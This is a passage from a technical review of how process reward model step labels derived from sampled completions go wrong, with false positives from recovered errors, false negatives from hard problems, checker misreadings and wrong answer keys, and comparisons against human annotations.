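The two rates also have different denominators. The table gives the share of right answers that contain a flaw, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of flaws that lead to a right answer. In the physics solutions, 24 of the 154 right answers contained an error (16%), while 24 of the 107 solutions with an error reached the right answer (22%). The second figure is closer to what matters for labels, but it covers only one continuation of each error, by the model that made it. The usual hard label is based on eight continuations and marks a flawed step correct if any of them reaches the right answer.

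In principle, the share of a completer's right answers that rest on flawed reasoning could be completely different from the share of flawed steps that are labelled correct. If a completer made no mistakes of its own and repaired every mistake it was given, none of its own right answers would rest on flawed reasoning, but every flawed step would be labelled correct. Nearly all the small models' right answers on the AIME problems rested on flawed reasoning, but right answers were so rare that few flawed steps would have been labelled correct.

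A flawed completion doesn't necessarily produce a wrong label. If the prefix is sound and the completer reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, the step's "correct" label is still accurate.

The rates show that a matching answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, especially on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that extra completions reduce the sampling noise in a label but can't eliminate correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

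### Solutions that pass without any completions

Some developers treat a solution as fully correct if its final answer is right, without running completions from its steps. The rate per solution then translates directly into wrong labels. If they labelled Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's solutions to Omni-MATH problems this way, about 43% would contain at least one flawed step with a positive label.

Ding and colleagues build part of their training data this way. They run completions only for solutions with wrong answers, because checking every step of solutions with right answers would take too much computation. To reduce mislabelling, they take their positive examples from problems that the model usually solves. They had found on ProcessBench that solutions labelled fully correct were much less likely to contain errors when the completer usually solved the problem unaided.

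Running the completions would probably not help much anyway. A solution with the right answer is itself a successful continuation of each of its prefixes, so if one success is enough for a step to pass, all of its steps have already passed. Ding and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, as a type of noise that completions can't effectively handle. They trace it to the assumption that a right answer means all the steps before it were right.

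They prefer easy problems, but note that a strong model may always recover the right answer on a very simple one, even from a wrong prefix. So although easy problems produce fewer flawed solutions, a flaw that does occur is more likely to go unnoticed. For whole solutions with right answers, the lower number of flawed solutions seems to matter more.

A model that reads the whole solution can also miss a flaw when the final answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it. Providing the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged by 30 percentage points. For right-answer solutions with an error, the share changed by −8 points (confidence interval −20 to +3), so there is no sign that knowing the answer helped with these, and it may have hurt.

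### Removing the open corrections

If explicit corrections cause many of the false positives, labels should improve when completions containing them no longer count as successes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tests this with a filter. A judge model reads each successful completion to check whether a later step explicitly revises or negates the step being judged. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the example with 133, the filter should count the strong completer's success as a failure, because that completion explicitly rejects $x + y = 13$ and $x - y = 10$.

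The team compared the labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the filter raised the labels' accuracy from 0.665 to 0.693 and their F1 from 0.671 to 0.729. With a judge that had twice as many parameters, accuracy was 0.703 and F1 was 0.730. The larger judge should be better at mathematics, so a difference of only 0.001 in F1 suggests that the gain comes mostly from spotting corrections, which is a fairly easy reading task.

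Some completers benefited more. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the completions as well as judging them, accuracy rose from 0.610 to 0.682 and F1 from 0.521 to 0.685. (The paper's running text gives 0.710 for the accuracy, but that figure belongs to the larger judge.)

The filter also makes mistakes. It can only change "correct" labels to "wrong", so it can't identify more sound steps. The F1 could hardly have risen so much unless it measures how well the labels identify *flawed* steps. If so, the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct imply that, out of every 100 steps, the filter correctly relabelled about seven flawed ones as wrong and mistakenly relabelled about four sound ones. The labels improved overall, but the filter made too many mistakes to be the "high-precision filter" that the paper describes.

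The effect on a reward model was larger. The team trained one PRM on the original labels for 128,000 solutions and another on the filtered labels. Filtering raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. (Recalculating F1 from the accuracies in the same table gives about 31 and 47.) It also raised accuracy in picking the best of eight solutions generated by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 71.5% to 74.7%.

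The breakdown of the ProcessBench result is the best evidence about the cause:

| Problems | Flawed solutions: finds the first error | Correct solutions: reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.2% → 55.6% | 92.7% → 94.5% |
| MATH | 21.5% → 41.9% | 77.8% → 78.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.6% → 22.5% | 60.1% → 61.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 12.9% → 20.8% | 54.6% → 55.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on flawed solutions, as one would expect if the model had learned from the original labels to accept errors that a completer could easily fix. In one example, a step in finding the prime factors of 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels gave this step a score of 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on filtered labels gave it 42.6.

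Even so, the filter's judge looks for explicit revisions, so it removes only the successes in which the completion openly corrects the earlier step. It misses cases where the completer replaces 20 with 19 without saying so. It also misses errors that cancel, false claims that the completer never uses, and guesses. Of the 24 flawed physics solutions with right answers, at most the eight with repaired or exploratory errors could have triggered such a filter. It would therefore have missed at least two thirds of them, though the proportion may differ for smaller models that continue someone else's work.

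## How does a sound step come to be labelled wrong?

A sound step gets the hard label "wrong" when every completion from it fails. With eight completions, that happens about 6% of the time if the completer's chance of success from the prefix is 0.3, and 66% of the time if it is 0.05. Several unrelated causes can make the chance that low even when the prefix contains no mistake. Some involve what the completer can do, and others involve how a program checks its answer.

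### The remaining problem is too hard

One OlympiadBench problem asks for all triples of positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = (abc)^2$. (The only solutions are 1, 2 and 3 in any order.) Ding and colleagues show a case in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved it in one of eight attempts. A solution might open by noting that the equation is symmetric, so $a$ can be taken as the largest. This step is correct and useful, but it leaves nearly all the work to do. If the model's chance of success stays at one in eight, there is a 34% chance that all eight completions from this step will fail and the sound step will be labelled wrong.

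A longer sound prefix may not solve this, even though it leaves less of the problem to finish. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested something close to this on ten open-weight models. For each model, they collected maths problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts. They then gave it the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning and let it finish. On the problems that all ten models found this hard, the best model reached the right answer only 9.2% of the time, and the worst 3.0%. The rates were higher, at about 20% to 35%, when each model was tested on all the problems that it had found hard itself.

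Li and Goyal weren't labelling steps, but their rates for the shared problems can be used to estimate how many prefixes would be labelled "wrong". With eight completions per prefix, at least 46% of these prefixes would have been labelled "wrong" if the best model wrote the completions, and at least 78% if the worst did. These are minimums because the calculation gives every prefix the same chance of success. If some prefixes are harder than others, all eight completions fail for more of them. The prefixes came from long, exploratory reasoning, so they may be harder to build on than the tidy steps of a written solution.

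Ding and colleagues point out that a model too weak for olympiad problems is unlikely to reach the right answer from any prefix. Its labels are then uninformative, because its rollouts fail after sound and flawed steps alike.

Indirect evidence suggests that sound steps are mislabelled more often on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from completions and one with labels from a large language model that judged each step. The PRM trained on completions reported no error in 91.2% of fully correct GSM8K solutions, compared with 99.0% for the other. On OlympiadBench the figures were 41.3% and 97.1%. Only the labels differed, so training on labels from completions probably made the PRM reject sound steps on hard problems. This doesn't happen with every dataset labelled from completions. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels reported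 no error in 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, though it also missed most of the errors in the flawed ones.

### Many steps remain

Even a fairly reliable completer will often fail when many steps remain. Suppose it gets each remaining step right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake. It then gets all $r$ remaining steps right with probability $0.8^r$, which is 64% for two steps and about 11% for ten.

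| Steps remaining | One completion succeeds | All eight completions fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 75% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% |

Early sound steps are therefore more likely to be mislabelled than late ones, even if every step is equally easy. Real completers catch some of their own mistakes, and steps vary in difficulty, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

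The risk also adds up when labelling goes through a solution in order and stops at the first step labelled wrong. When an eleven-step solution has its only mistake in the last step, the labels place the error correctly only if all ten sound steps pass. Under the same assumptions, all ten pass 23% of the time, so the labels would place the error too early in the other 77%.

The binary search that Luo and colleagues use would do much better here. It would test step 6, then step 9, then step 10, and find the error about 96% of the time, because it never tests the risky opening steps. This advantage disappears when the real error is near the start, because the search then has to test the early steps too.

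*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists "early-step bias" among the limitations of completion-based labels, meaning that labels for the first steps are less accurate because more is still uncertain. It adds that overly pessimistic values can make a search discard partial solutions that would have worked.

### The approach is unfamiliar

Even when a step is valid and leaves little work, the completer may fail because it has rarely seen anything like it. The earlier problem about the remainder of $7^{100}$ on division by 13 has an unusual solution that begins, "In base 7, the number is a 1 followed by 100 zeros, and 13 becomes 16." Long division in base 7 then produces remainders that repeat every 12 digits, so this solution is about as short as the usual one. But a small model that has rarely divided in base 7 could easily fail eight times in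 a row.

Sun and colleagues saw signs of this in the 1,000 steps they took from PRM800K. They compared how often the completers succeeded after each step with how often they succeeded from the problem alone. Some steps that people had marked as correct seemed to make success slightly less likely, which Sun and colleagues attributed to "unconventional reasoning". That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate unfamiliar reasoning from other causes.

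Li and Goyal's experiment gives some reason to think that difficulty matters more than unfamiliarity. Several of their models had learned to reason by training on the output of a larger "teacher" model, but they did no better when the partial reasoning came from their own teacher than when it came from another model. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, gained nothing from having its teacher Qwen3-235B as the guide instead of another model. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, these models should have done better with their teacher's reasoning, because they knew its style.

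### The completion is cut off or its answer is misread

Developers limit how long a completion can be. In the problem about $7^{100}$, one sound step replaces $7^{100}$ with $10^{50}$. A completer that then multiplies by 10 fifty times, taking the remainder each time, might hit the limit at the fortieth multiplication without having made a mistake. The completion still counts as a failure because it has no final answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checking, notes that penalising cut-off responses adds noise to the rewards in reinforcement learning. It should add noise to step labels too, and early steps are again at greater risk because they leave more to write.

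A completion can also reach the right answer but fail the check. The checker is usually a program that compares the final answer with the reference answer using fixed rules. If the reference answer is "x > 2" and the completion ends with the interval (2, ∞), the program may reject it.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a widely used checker rejects correct answers in a large collection of maths problems. The checker had rejected 226,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, and two language models independently judged whether each answer was right. Both accepted 87,000 of them, or 38.5%. A manual review of 200 of these found one that was wrong. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary words in the answer, followed by formatting and notation.

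One of their results is especially relevant to hard labels. During reinforcement learning, a model made eight attempts at each problem. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for 50% of the problems, but the two judges put the figure at 35%. So about three in ten of the problems with eight apparent failures had at least one right attempt. This rate is probably higher than usual, because Xu and colleagues had picked problems on which the same checker accepted exactly one of four earlier responses. That favours problems whose answers the checker tends to misread.

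Completions of the same problem tend to write the answer in the same form, so a checker that can't read one of them may reject them all, and running more completions does little to help. If misreadings were independent, occasional ones would hardly affect hard labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on 500 MATH problems and accepted no wrong ones. At that rate, the chance of independently rejecting eight right answers in a row would be less than one in ten million. But Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures across eight attempts at the same problem, though they caution that the problem's difficulty may explain part of it.

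### The reference answer is wrong

An error in the answer key can cause sound steps to be labelled "wrong" and flawed steps to be labelled "right". Suppose a problem asks how many multiples of 3 or 5 there are below 100. The right answer is 46, but the key says 47 because its author counted 100 as a multiple of 5 below 100. A completer that makes no mistakes will answer 46 from every sound step, so all of those steps will be labelled "wrong". If a solution instead contains the flawed step "There are 20 multiples of 5 below 100", a completer that builds on it will get 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, and the step will be labelled "right".

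Ding and colleagues may have run into this when they looked for more training problems. Adding GSM8K problems to their MATH data helped somewhat, but adding synthetic problem sets from NuminaMath, a large collection drawn from many sources, made the resulting PRM much worse. They suspect that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. An unsolvable problem has the same effect as a wrong reference answer, since no sound reasoning can lead to the listed answer.

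A sound step can also be labelled wrong when a correct final answer is marked as incorrect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right. Either the reference answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent one.

### What the unaided success rate reveals

Most of these causes also make the completer fail when it starts from the bare problem, so its unaided success rate should help predict false negatives. Ding and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, using two general-purpose Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen mathematics models (1.5 and 7 billion) as completers. Each completer attempted every problem 16 times to measure its unaided success rate, then ran eight completions from each step to produce hard labels. Ding and colleagues compared the first error according to these labels with the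 first error according to the human experts.

For all four completers, the labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems with a low unaided success rate. (Labels that placed it too late followed a different pattern, which varied with the completer.)

A routine first step barely changes a completer's chance of solving the problem. If the completer solves a problem 5% of the time, it still succeeds about 5% of the time after a sound but routine opening, and that opening gets the label "wrong" about two thirds of the time.

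The finding doesn't show which cause is responsible, because a hard problem, a long solution and an answer that the checker can't read all lower the unaided success rate. But it helps identify labels that deserve little trust. Sun and colleagues note that on complex problems, a fixed number of completions may all fail, both from the start and from the step. If the completer fails every time without the step, further failures with it provide almost no information about the step.

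Ding and colleagues rescale soft labels by the completer's unaided success rate and label steps only for problems where that rate is high enough. Leaving out the other problems avoids many false negatives, but the training data then contain fewer of the hard problems on which a PRM would be most useful.

### Why a failure is harder to interpret than a recovery

When a completer recovers from a flawed step, it often writes down the correction, such as "Wait, 100 is not below 100", which a judge model can read as direct evidence about the earlier step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* points out that a failure gives no comparable evidence. After the sound step "There are 19 multiples of 5 below 100", a completion might add 33 and 19 and answer 52. It fails because it counts some numbers twice, and it doesn't show whether the 19 was right. After the flawed count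 of 20, a completion could make the same mistake and answer 53.

If the first mistake in every failed completion came after the prefix, the prefix would be sound. To know that a later mistake is the first, however, a judge must also check the prefix, and the completions were meant to replace that check.

The checking problems are easier to fix because they leave traces. A cut-off completion has no final answer, so developers can exclude it or raise the limit. For misread answers, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck those that the rule-based program rejects. Using it during reinforcement learning raised pass rates by up to 10% on their maths benchmarks. Wrong reference answers are harder to spot, but a reference answer may be wrong if several good completers agree on a different one.

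When the completer couldn't finish the problem, correcting the label requires new information, such as more completions, a different completer or a separate judgement of the step. Wang and colleagues, who developed Athena, keep only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. This removes a sound step from the training data if only the weak completer fails from it, but keeps the step with the wrong label if both fail.

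*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* leaves false negatives to the training stage. The team first trains a PRM on labels from which the judge has removed open corrections. Wherever the PRM's score differs from a label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. They do this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. The method assumes that most labels are right, so a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad prediction. This assumption is weakest where false negatives cluster. If most sound openings to hard problems are labelled "wrong", the PRM may learn to reject them, and its scores will then agree with the bad labels instead of replacing them.

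The results don't settle whether the relabelling repairs false negatives. On the four parts of ProcessBench, it raised by 10 to 13 percentage points the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first error. The share of correct solutions that the PRM cleared, a more direct test, rose by 6.2 points on Omni-MATH but hardly changed on the other three parts. Some of the gain on flawed solutions could still come from fewer false negatives, since a PRM that rejects an earlier sound step can't get credit for finding the real error.

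The team's example of a false negative is a step that correctly converts 212 from base 3 to 23. The PRM trained on the original labels scored this step 40.3 out of 100, and the one trained with relabelling scored it 89.1. But the PRM trained on the filtered labels, with no relabelling, scored it 90.6. The filter never restores a "correct" label, so restored labels for sound steps can't explain the rise from 40.3 to 90.6.

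## How often are the labels wrong when people check them?

Four teams have compared labels from completions with labels from people. Depending on the study, 14% to 39% of the step labels from completions were wrong. One team counted whole solutions instead and found that the labels misplaced the first error in more than half of them. All four teams used the usual rule, under which a step passes if at least one completion succeeds.

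| Source | Human labels | Completer | Completions per step | Labels that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd team | 160 GSM8K steps | LLaMA2-13B | 4 | 85.0% of steps |
| | | LLaMA2-70B | 4 | 86% |
| Wang and colleagues (Athena) | steps from 50 PRM800K problems | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8 | 78.2% of steps |
| | | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 8 | 80.1% |
| | | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 8 | 83.4% |
| | | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 8 | 84.7% |
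| | | Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, where they agree | 8 each | 94.1% |
| *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* | PRM800K test steps | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | probably 8 | 65.5% of steps (F1 0.698) |
| | | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | | 66.5% (0.650) |
| | | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | | 64.6% (0.674) |
| | | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | | 66.5% (0.671) |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | | 61.0% (0.521) |
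| | | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | | 61.0% (0.551) |
| | | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | | 63.1% (0.549) |
| Ding and colleagues | ProcessBench solutions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 43.8% of solutions |
| | | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8 | 48.2% |

### What each team checked

The Math-Shepherd team labelled 160 steps from GSM8K's training set by hand. With four completions per step from the 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels matched the team's labels. Accuracy fell with more completions, which the team attributed to false positives. That makes sense, since every extra completion gives a flawed step another chance to be labelled correct, but they don't report how many false positives there were.

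The 86% is based on only 160 steps, so its margin of error is about five percentage points. The smaller completer's 85.0% is lower by only one or two steps.

They also tried two ways of labelling steps by comparing them with a reference solution, and both were much less accurate than using completions. In one, a language model decides whether the step follows from any step of the reference solution, and it was right 61.3% or 75.6% of the time, depending on the model. The other accepts a step if its number matches the number in any reference step, and it was right 75.0% of the time.

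But the 86% probably overstates how good the labels are in the dataset that the team went on to build. Those labels came from a different completer, LLemma-7B, with eight completions per step, and about 60% of the solutions were for the harder MATH problems. The completers in the test had also trained on an expanded version of GSM8K's training set, the source of the 160 steps. When the team trained a 70B completer without those problems, its labels were markedly further from the human ones. The team concluded that a completer should see the questions in advance. That is good advice for labelling a fixed set of problems, but the 86% is weak evidence of label quality on problems new to the completer.

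Wang and colleagues, who developed Athena, drew 50 problems at random from PRM800K. Their four completers labelled 78.2% to 84.7% of the steps correctly. When they kept only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agreed, accuracy rose to 93.8% to 95.2%, depending on the pair.

The reported accuracies also reveal how many steps this filter throws away. When two yes-or-no labels disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let $q$ be the share of steps on which Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B agree. Adding up their correct labels gives

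$$0.782 + 0.834 = 2 \times 0.941 \, q + (1 - q)$$

so $q$ is about 0.70. The filter discards the other 30% of the steps. Both completers are wrong on only about 4% of all steps, which is close to what one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

Two similar completers are much less useful for checking each other because they share many mistakes. By the same calculation, the two weak ones agree on about 90% of steps and are both wrong on about 16%. The two strong ones agree on about 96% and are both wrong on about 14%. The labels they agree on are only 82.3% accurate for the weak pair and 85.6% for the strong pair.

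Ding and colleagues used ProcessBench to estimate how noisy their own training data would be, because nobody had labelled that data by hand. They count a solution as noisy if the completions and the human experts disagree about where the first error is or whether there is one. By this measure, 56.2% of solutions were noisy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Their denoising method, which relies partly on avoiding problems that the completer rarely solves, reduced these figures to 19.1% and 29.4%.

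### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The error rates in the table aren't all measured the same way, so they don't show that Math-Shepherd's labels are the best and Ding and colleagues' the worst. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct appears in two of the studies, with an error rate of 33.5% in one and 51.8% in the other. The first rate counts steps and the second counts solutions, and a single wrong label can misplace the first error in a solution.

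The problems also differ in difficulty, from GSM8K's grade-school problems to the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, and the labels probably include more false negatives on the harder ones.

The share of flawed steps in the sample may matter even more. If a completer's labels pass 95% of sound steps and 50% of flawed ones, they are about 90% accurate when 12% of the steps are flawed. When half the steps are flawed, accuracy falls to 72.5%, even though the pass rate for each kind of step is unchanged.

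Wang and colleagues report that people rated 76% of the steps in PRM800K good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. A rule that passed every step without running any completions would therefore be right 88% of the time if neutral steps count as correct, or 76% if they count as wrong. None of the four completers reached 88% on its own, though the 50 problems in their test may have had a somewhat different mix of ratings. An accuracy of 83% on PRM800K is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, even though a rule that passes everything is useless for training a reward model because it never finds an error.

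### Separating the two kinds of error

None of the four teams reports how many flawed steps passed and how many sound steps failed. The Math-Shepherd team mentions false positives only to explain the falling accuracy. Ding and colleagues come closest, charting how often the labels place the first error too early or too late, but they give no totals. No known later audit reports the two rates separately.

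Reporting accuracy separately for "correct" and "incorrect" labels needn't take much work. For *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge steps directly, without completions, then checked 90 of the labelled solutions by hand. They agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had called fully correct and 70% of those where it had found an error. A similar check of labels from completions would show a developer which kind of label to distrust.

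*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with problems that include images, models how likely a "correct" label is to be unreliable. The likelihood falls as more completions succeed. For example, suppose that prefix values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the completer makes eight attempts at each prefix. If exactly one attempt succeeds, there is a 23% chance that the prefix's value is below 0.1. If four succeed, the chance is less than 0.1%. But a prefix can have a high value and still contain an error, so a model of this kind can't replace a comparison with human labels.

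The results in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, allow a partial answer, because they include an F1 score as well as the accuracy. This is the ordinary F1 from statistics, which measures how well the labels detect one class of steps. (ProcessBench's F1 is a different calculation.) Let $A$ be the accuracy and $F$ the F1 score. Let $T$ be the true positives as a share of all steps, meaning the steps that belong to the class and have the right label. Since $1 - A$ is the share of steps with a wrong label,

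$$F = \frac{2T}{2T + (1 - A)} \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad T = \frac{F(1 - A)}{2(1 - F)}$$

To use the formula, one has to know whether the class is "sound steps" or "flawed steps". The team doesn't specify this, and its discussion reads as if the class were sound steps, but the numbers point the other way. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, $A$ is 0.665 and $F$ is 0.671, so

$$T = \frac{0.671 \times 0.335}{2 \times 0.329} \approx 0.342$$

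$T$ is about 0.413 for the labels without the open corrections. The filter never changes a label from "wrong" to "correct", so the true positives must be flawed steps labelled "wrong". The same happens with all seven completers.

Out of every 100 steps, then, the unfiltered labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct divide up like this:

| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed steps** | unknown | 34.2 |
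| **Sound steps** | 32.3 | unknown |

Flawed steps that passed and sound steps that failed add up to 33.5 of the 100 steps, but accuracy and F1 alone don't determine how many there are of each. The total number of flawed steps could be anywhere from 34.2, if every error were a sound step that failed, to 67.7, if every error were a flawed step that passed.

The rest of the team's results narrow this down, assuming that all of them are for the same steps. The filtered labels from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B correctly mark 45.0 of every 100 steps as wrong, so at least 45.0 must be flawed. The unfiltered labels from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct correctly pass 40.6, so at most 59.4 can be flawed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, these limits imply the following error rates:

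| Flawed steps per 100 | Flawed steps that pass (false positives) | Sound steps that fail (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 45.0 | 24% | 41% |
| 59.4 | 42% | 20% |

The real rates lie between the two rows. So at least about a quarter of the flawed steps pass and at least a fifth of the sound steps fail, and the two rates can't both be at their minimum. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the completer, between 50% and 62% of flawed steps pass and between 0% and 26% of sound steps fail. The two completers have similar accuracies, 66.5% and 63.1%, but more flawed steps pass with the larger one.

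Across all of PRM800K, people rated 12% of the steps as bad, far fewer than the 45% to 59% that are flawed in this sample, so the team presumably tested its labels on a selection with many more errors. This could explain why its accuracies are much lower than those of Wang and colleagues, who also used PRM800K. If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had the same error rates on a sample with 12% flawed steps, its accuracy would be between 71% and 93%, not 63.1%. Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of 83.4% and 84.7% with their two large completers, which are within that range, so the two studies may not disagree.

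### How far can the human labels be trusted?

All of these comparisons use human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes too. Zeng and colleagues put the accuracy of PRM800K's labels at around 80%, though the evidence is weak because their only source is a GitHub discussion.

The 80% also fits poorly with the other results if it refers to single steps. If a fifth of the human labels were wrong at random, even perfect automatic labels would match only 80% of them. Yet the two strong completers matched more than 83%, and the mixed pairs matched about 94% of the steps on which they agreed. Either the automatic and human labels tend to be wrong on the same steps, or the 80% refers to whole solutions. The second explanation seems more likely, because Zeng and colleagues compare the 80% with the share of whole solutions that their own method labelled correctly. If 80% of ten-step solutions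 have no wrong label, and mistakes are spread evenly, only about 2% of the steps are mislabelled.

Errors of this size can't account for much of the noise. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, and these mistakes are independent of the completer's, a measured accuracy of 66.5% corresponds to a real accuracy of 68.3%. If people and completers struggle with the same steps, the measured accuracy could even be too high, because a shared mistake counts as a match.

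The exact position of the first error is much less certain. Yeadon and colleagues had two sets of labels for their physics solutions, one from physicists and one from a debate between the language models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When both sets gave a step for the first error, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random guessing. This compares people with language models, so it doesn't show how well people agree with one another.

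The better evidence for that is a pilot in which six annotators independently checked the same 18 solutions. On average, any two of them agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counts as agreement.

These figures are probably worse than they would be for school mathematics, because the physics questions were extremely hard and the annotators were still using a draft of the instructions. They disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. After the pilot, Yeadon and colleagues settled on the rule that trying and abandoning an approach isn't itself an error, but any false claim made along the way is. The annotators might have agreed more often if they'd had that rule from the start.

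Even so, people seem to find it much easier to tell that a solution is wrong than to find exactly where it goes wrong. This matters most for the noise rates from Ding and colleagues, who count a label as noise even if it is only one step away from the one a human marked. Some of the noise in their 51.8% and 56.2% could be cases where an expert might reasonably have chosen the neighbouring step.

ProcessBench limits this problem by including a solution only if at least three experts gave the same answer. But training data with millions of automatically labeled steps will contain many solutions on which experts wouldn't agree. If completions also do worse on those solutions, the share of misplaced errors could be higher in real training data than on ProcessBench.

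## Would a stronger completer, more completions or another cut-off fix the labels?

Each of these changes reduces one kind of error but usually increases the other. Under the usual rule, a step passes if at least one of N completions reaches the right answer. Suppose that a single completion succeeds with probability $s$ from a sound prefix and $f$ from a flawed one. A sound step then fails only if all N completions fail, and a flawed step passes unless all N fail:

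$$\text{false-negative rate} = (1-s)^N \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = 1-(1-f)^N$$

More completions therefore produce fewer false negatives but more false positives. A stronger completer tends to have the same effect, because it makes fewer mistakes of its own (a higher $s$) and repairs more of the mistakes in the prefix (a higher $f$). The table compares three invented completers.

| Completer | $s$ | $f$ | N | Sound steps that fail | Flawed steps that pass |
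|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| | | | 8 | almost none | 94% |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1 | 80% | 2% |
| | | | 8 | 17% | 15% |
| | | | 32 | 0.1% | 48% |
| Guesser with four options | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| | | | 8 | 10% | 90% |

With eight completions, the weak completer's labels are much more useful than the strong one's, which pass nearly every step. Under this rule, the strong completer does best with a single completion and the weak one with about twelve. At that number, the weak completer's labels fail 7% of sound steps and pass 22% of flawed ones.

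The guesser ignores the prefix and picks one of four options at random, so sound and flawed steps pass equally often. Its labels therefore contain no information about whether a step is valid, however many completions it writes.

The values of $s$ and $f$ vary across real prefixes, and some flawed steps are as easy to continue from as sound ones. In the problem about $7^{100}$, the false remark that 13 is the fifth prime doesn't change the chance of success. For a step like that, $f$ is about equal to $s$, so changing N can't help.

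### More completions

The standard error of a soft label, meaning its typical sampling error, is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$, where $V$ is the value of the prefix and $N$ is the number of completions. At a value of 0.5, the error is about 0.18 with eight completions, 0.09 with 32 and 0.04 with 128, so halving it takes four times as many completions.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that the share of successes is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it equals the value on average, and that no other unbiased estimate from the same completions has a lower variance. Reducing the variance further requires extra information, which they get from the completions of the *next* step. The value before a step is an average over the steps that might follow, so the next step's success count also provides information about the current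 one.

In the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, five of eight completions succeeded from step 1 and three of eight from step 2. Weighting step 1's success rate by 0.7 and step 2's by 0.3 would give step 1 a combined label of 0.55 instead of 0.625. Sun, Li and colleagues choose the weights by estimating how much the value tends to change from one step to the next. In a simulation, combining made labels from eight completions per step about as precise as labels from ten, without extra sampling. On 500 MATH problems, a model trained on combined labels was 2.2 percentage points better at picking the best of 32 solutions than one trained on uncombined labels.

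"Unbiased" here refers only to the value. If a completer recovers from a flawed step 30% of the time, a million completions will give a soft label very close to 0.3 and a hard label of "correct". Combining steps could even make some labels worse as judgements of validity, because a sound step just before an error would get a lower label from the low count that follows it.

The same limit applies to the count-based training that Li and colleagues use for BetaPRM. An ordinary PRM learns to reproduce the share of successes, so it treats 6 successes out of 16 as if the true value were exactly 0.375. BetaPRM instead learns to predict a distribution that makes the observed count likely. This keeps it from fitting every random variation in the samples, but it still learns the completer's chance of success.

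Sun and colleagues, who compared completions with human labels on 1,000 PRM800K steps, tried to remove chance by weighting completions instead of counting them equally. Each completion's weight is the logarithm of its perplexity, which is higher when the completer assigns its words lower probabilities. They argue that this calculates the probability of a right answer directly. But chance still determines which completions are sampled, and the formula gives *more* weight to the less likely ones, which is hard to reconcile with their argument.

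*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that hard labels stayed far from human labels regardless of the number of completions, so precision isn't the main problem.

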